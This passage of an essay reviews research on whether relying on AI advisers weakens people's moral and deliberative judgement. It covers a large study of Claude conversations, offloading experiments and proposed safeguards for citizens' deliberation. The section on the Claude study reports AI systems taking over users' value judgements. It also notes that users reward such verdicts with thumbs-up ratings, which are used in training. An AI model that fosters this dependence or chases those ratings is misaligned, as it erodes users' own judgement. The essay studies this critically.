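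It is safer to assume that people need judgement to check moral advice. The driver would have to understand her own objection to notice an AI representative giving the wrong reasons for her view. Regulators and journalists can do some of the checking for everyone, as the Dutch data protection authority did when it tested voting chatbots. But they need judgement too, and they may use the same AI tools.

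Researchers can directly test whether people who rely on AI get worse at judging without it, but so far they have mainly done so with other kinds of task.

Losing some skills hardly matters. Landes and colleagues think map reading is valuable only because it gets people to places, whereas moral skill is part of being human, so getting better at cooking or driving could not make up for losing it. Even if they are wrong, there is a practical reason to worry about losing moral skill, because a town whose residents can't check its AI adviser has no good way of knowing when to stop using it.

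### Asking a chatbot for moral verdicts

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether people hand over their moral judgements to AI. It covers 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The other two were at the University of Toronto, and one of them was also at the ACS Research Group.

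The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Because they treat values as something each person has to discover for herself, they rated how far the user had left value judgements to the AI.

| Rating | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement |
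| Mild | The user sometimes asks what the AI thinks about values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks the AI to decide what is right or wrong, such as whether he is a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement, for instance by trusting only the AI's ethical guidance |

Suppose the driver asks whether she is being unfair to the police. If Claude asks her what fairness would require of them, the conversation is rated "none". If she keeps asking Claude for verdicts and accepts them, the conversation is rated moderate or severe. These ratings measure only the potential for distortion, because a verdict she accepts without thinking may still fit her values.

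Severe cases were rare. For value judgements, they made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also describe 7,883 conversations rated moderate or severe, which would be about one in 190 if all of them came from the main sample. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the figure the researchers use as an illustration, even the lowest of these rates would mean 10,000 severe cases a day.

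The risk was greater when people talked about their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development. The figure for society and culture, the category closest to the town's decisions, was about 5%. The AI's value judgements were mostly about someone the user knew, such as whether a partner was manipulative. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely argued with them.

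To look for trends, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the sharp rise, but the researchers can't say whether the models caused it. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or better models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so complaints about those mistakes took up less of the feedback. A change in topics doesn't fully explain the trend, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics.

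Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. The exception was conversations with signs, often the user's expressed regret, that a value judgement or action had actually gone against the user's values. People seem to like getting a verdict at the time, which matters because companies use such ratings to train their models. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers on how helpful, honest and harmless they were. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. This kind of training may therefore not solve the problem, but it doesn't seem to make it much worse.

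Anthropic has an interest in the results, and Claude models did the screening and rating. On a sample that people also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs, but the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The researchers published their instructions to the models, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots.

Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether anyone's judgement got worse, because they examined each conversation separately and didn't follow users over time. They also define disempowerment by what happens to a person's beliefs, judgements and actions, and explicitly not by whether the person loses an ability. A man who asks Claude whether he was wrong to shout at his brother may have asked his sister such questions for years, and he may later argue against Claude's answer. The conversation might show neither.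 In the main sample, the researchers found no user who had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, but they could have found one only if the user had said so in the same conversation. The study is therefore good evidence that some people give up occasions to practise moral judgement, but not that they become worse at it.

### Experiments on offloading

In a survey often cited in this debate, Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more often reported weaker critical thinking. In another, Lee and colleagues found that office workers who had more confidence in AI reported doing less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported doing more. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, point out that such surveys can't establish cause and rely on people's opinions of their own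 thinking. The correlation with AI use could also arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets the AI. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven of them, with 10,462 participants, in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants learned about a topic such as gardening from either a language model or a web search, then wrote advice based on what they had learned. Those who used the model reported shallower knowledge. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* adds that this happened even in tests that gave both groups identical facts. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn less deeply from a ready-made summary because it spares them the work of finding sources and putting them together.

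According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people judged the advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found the advice from the language-model group less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. These ratings are stronger evidence than the writers' own reports. However, PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, and people might make more effort when a decision affects them. The experiments also show only that people learned less about a topic. Evidence of deskilling would have to show that they became worse at learning about the next one.

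Zhi and colleagues used a task much closer to the town's. Their 393 American participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision, using seven documents, including a government brochure, a campaign pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder. A chatbot built on GPT-4o and loaded with all the documents was available in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all.

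Essays gained a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors and made-up information. When participants had only 10 minutes, starting with the chatbot helped. Those who had it for the first third of the time averaged 3.80 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those who never had it. When participants had 30 minutes, those who started without the chatbot did better. The evidence is strong that the chatbot's effect depended on the time available, but weaker that it harmed essays written in 30 minutes. The researchers call this harm a "trend" in their results, although they write in their abstract that the chatbot "impaired" performance.

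The memory test results were more worrying. Participants had to summarise each document's main idea without looking at it. Among those with 30 minutes, people who had used the chatbot from the start remembered less than those who never had it. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved memory among people who started without the chatbot, but not among those who started with it. The groups rated their own critical thinking similarly, so these ratings did not reveal the difference.

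With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot in the last third wrote less one-sided essays than people who never got it, and they made about as many arguments. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer, so an essay with five for and one against would score 4. A balanced essay isn't always better, since the evidence may favour one side. But people who have to live with their opponents' votes need to know their opponents' arguments, and using a chatbot after forming a view may help them find the ones they missed.

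*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) is the closest test of deskilling because it measured how people performed after losing access to AI. In its reading experiment, 168 people worked on comprehension problems, about half of them with AI at first. Everyone did the last three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 76% of these three, compared with 89% for the others, and also skipped more problems. Earlier experiments with mathematics produced the same pattern.

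This result supports the claim that people who rely on AI do worse without it, at least for a short time. But the researchers attribute it partly to lower persistence, and someone who gives up sooner has not necessarily lost a skill. The experiment was too short to show whether people would recover after a few more problems or get worse with a year of AI use.

The results apply only partly to values. A resident who remembers less about the cameras will find it harder to explain the disadvantages of each option, so the memory result is directly relevant there. It is weaker evidence of how she weighs those disadvantages. The water essays earned points for listing arguments, and a participant could list six good ones and then choose carelessly. People also bring their own experience to moral questions. The driver doesn't need a document to remember why unequal mistakes matter to her, but her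 neighbour, who knows nobody the police have wrongly stopped, may depend on what he reads.

### Advisers that point things out

Defenders of AI advice can reply that whether it deskills people depends on how the adviser is designed. Landes and colleagues distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration. In their example, Rahij and Sonja are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it is raining. If he tells Sonja, her knowledge depends on his reliability, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. Similarly, an AI adviser can tell the teacher to require a warrant, or it can prompt her to consider what a judge would add to a police officer's decision and let her draw the conclusion.

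People can also learn by inspiration from an unreliable source. Sonja and Rahij have a running joke that the other has got the statistics wrong in a paper. One day the joke makes Sonja think about her current draft, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, an AI system doesn't have to be wise or sincere to make a resident think of something she had missed. Landes and colleagues also mention research in which professional players of the board game Go improved after watching AI play. So AI can strengthen a skill, although Go players find out whether a new strategy works by winning or losing, and voters rarely get such clear feedback.

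On this basis, they favour Socratic advisers, which question users instead of telling them what to do. They accept that this approach is limited, because people can learn from it only what they have the patience and ability to work out. Their argument is conceptual, and they didn't test it on users. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, describe an experiment by Enríquez in which a language model asked people to spell out the arguments for their own views, without giving them new information. These people's positions became less extreme, apparently because they considered other perspectives more, and they felt as much in control as other participants did. The result is encouraging, but more moderate views don't necessarily reflect greater skill, and the experiment doesn't show whether people reflected better afterwards without the AI.

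A Socratic adviser also has to compete with ordinary chatbots. The Claude users who let it make moral judgements for them asked for verdicts and seemed to like getting them. If the town's adviser answers the shopkeeper's question with another question, the shopkeeper can quickly get a direct answer from a chatbot on his phone.

### Safeguards and whether anyone has tested them

Enríquez and colleagues propose four safeguards against over-reliance but cite no tests of them. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) wrote *Deliberative Muscles & AI* for DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. The paper describes seven "muscles" that people exercise when they deliberate: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. It suggests ways of using AI to strengthen each one, and the table includes four of these suggestions.

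| Safeguard | Proposed by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve anything AI writes | Enríquez and colleagues | No direct test |
| AI offers several options instead of one recommendation | Enríquez and colleagues | No test cited |
| AI help is off unless people ask for it | Enríquez and colleagues | No test cited |
| The design makes people do some of the work | Enríquez and colleagues | Partly tested: Zhi and colleagues made some people start alone |
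| AI asks people about their values before they deliberate | Chwalisz and colleagues | Partly tested: Li and colleagues' reflector slightly improved discussions |
| AI drafts a summary for the group to revise | Chwalisz and colleagues | Used in an assembly, but no test of people's abilities cited |
| AI points out objections the group has passed over | Chwalisz and colleagues | No test cited |
| AI privately coaches inexperienced facilitators | Chwalisz and colleagues | No test cited |

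Making people do some of the work themselves has the best support, but Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that people need enough time for it to help. Participants who had to begin alone benefited when they had 30 minutes but did worse when they had only 10. If the council gives residents a week to consider the cameras, it could reasonably ask them to write down their own view before the adviser becomes available, but the same rule might leave them less prepared if they have only an evening.

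Some of the other safeguards may be weak. Requiring approval won't achieve much if people approve without reading, and few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written. Making AI optional doesn't protect the people most eager to hand over their judgement. Chwalisz and colleagues themselves doubt the value of offering several ready-made options, at least when a group is imagining possible futures. They think a tool that returns three scenarios is still close to an oracle, because participants may never come up with a better fourth.

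Even the reflective tools that Chwalisz and colleagues recommend may form people's views for them. One example is Cartographer, which assemblies in Japan have used to help members work out what they think before talking to each other. Shutaro Aoyama, one of its developers, warns that such a system can write a coherent view for someone and present it as their own, which he calls "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience). To their credit, Chwalisz and colleagues quote him. But one of them co-founded Dembrane, whose software they also use as an example of AI that strengthens deliberation, so independent tests would be especially useful.

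They also point out that a professional facilitator who does all the work can leave a group no better at running its own discussions than it was at the start. If the town's council always hires someone to draw out quiet residents and summarise what they say, the residents may never learn to do either. An AI system that coached them and gradually reduced its help might leave them more capable than a good professional would.

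Chwalisz and colleagues use a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer to separate helpful tools from harmful ones. A tool is complementary if people keep the ability it supports when they no longer have the tool, as people who train with an abacus remain good at arithmetic, and competitive if that ability declines. They admit that many of the tools have not been tested this way, so they reason about the likely effects and call for long-term studies.

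Krakauer's distinction suggests a way to test the deskilling argument. Researchers could randomly assign residents to use an AI adviser that gives answers, one that asks questions, or no AI for every local decision over a year. Everyone would then judge a new proposal, such as using drones to film public events, without AI. They would say what would be lost under each option, explain an opponent's reasons and spot a mistake in a piece of advice. If the people who had been given answers did worse than those who had used no AI, the deskilling argument would finally have direct support. If they did equally well, any harm from relying on the adviser would have to come from something other than lost skill.
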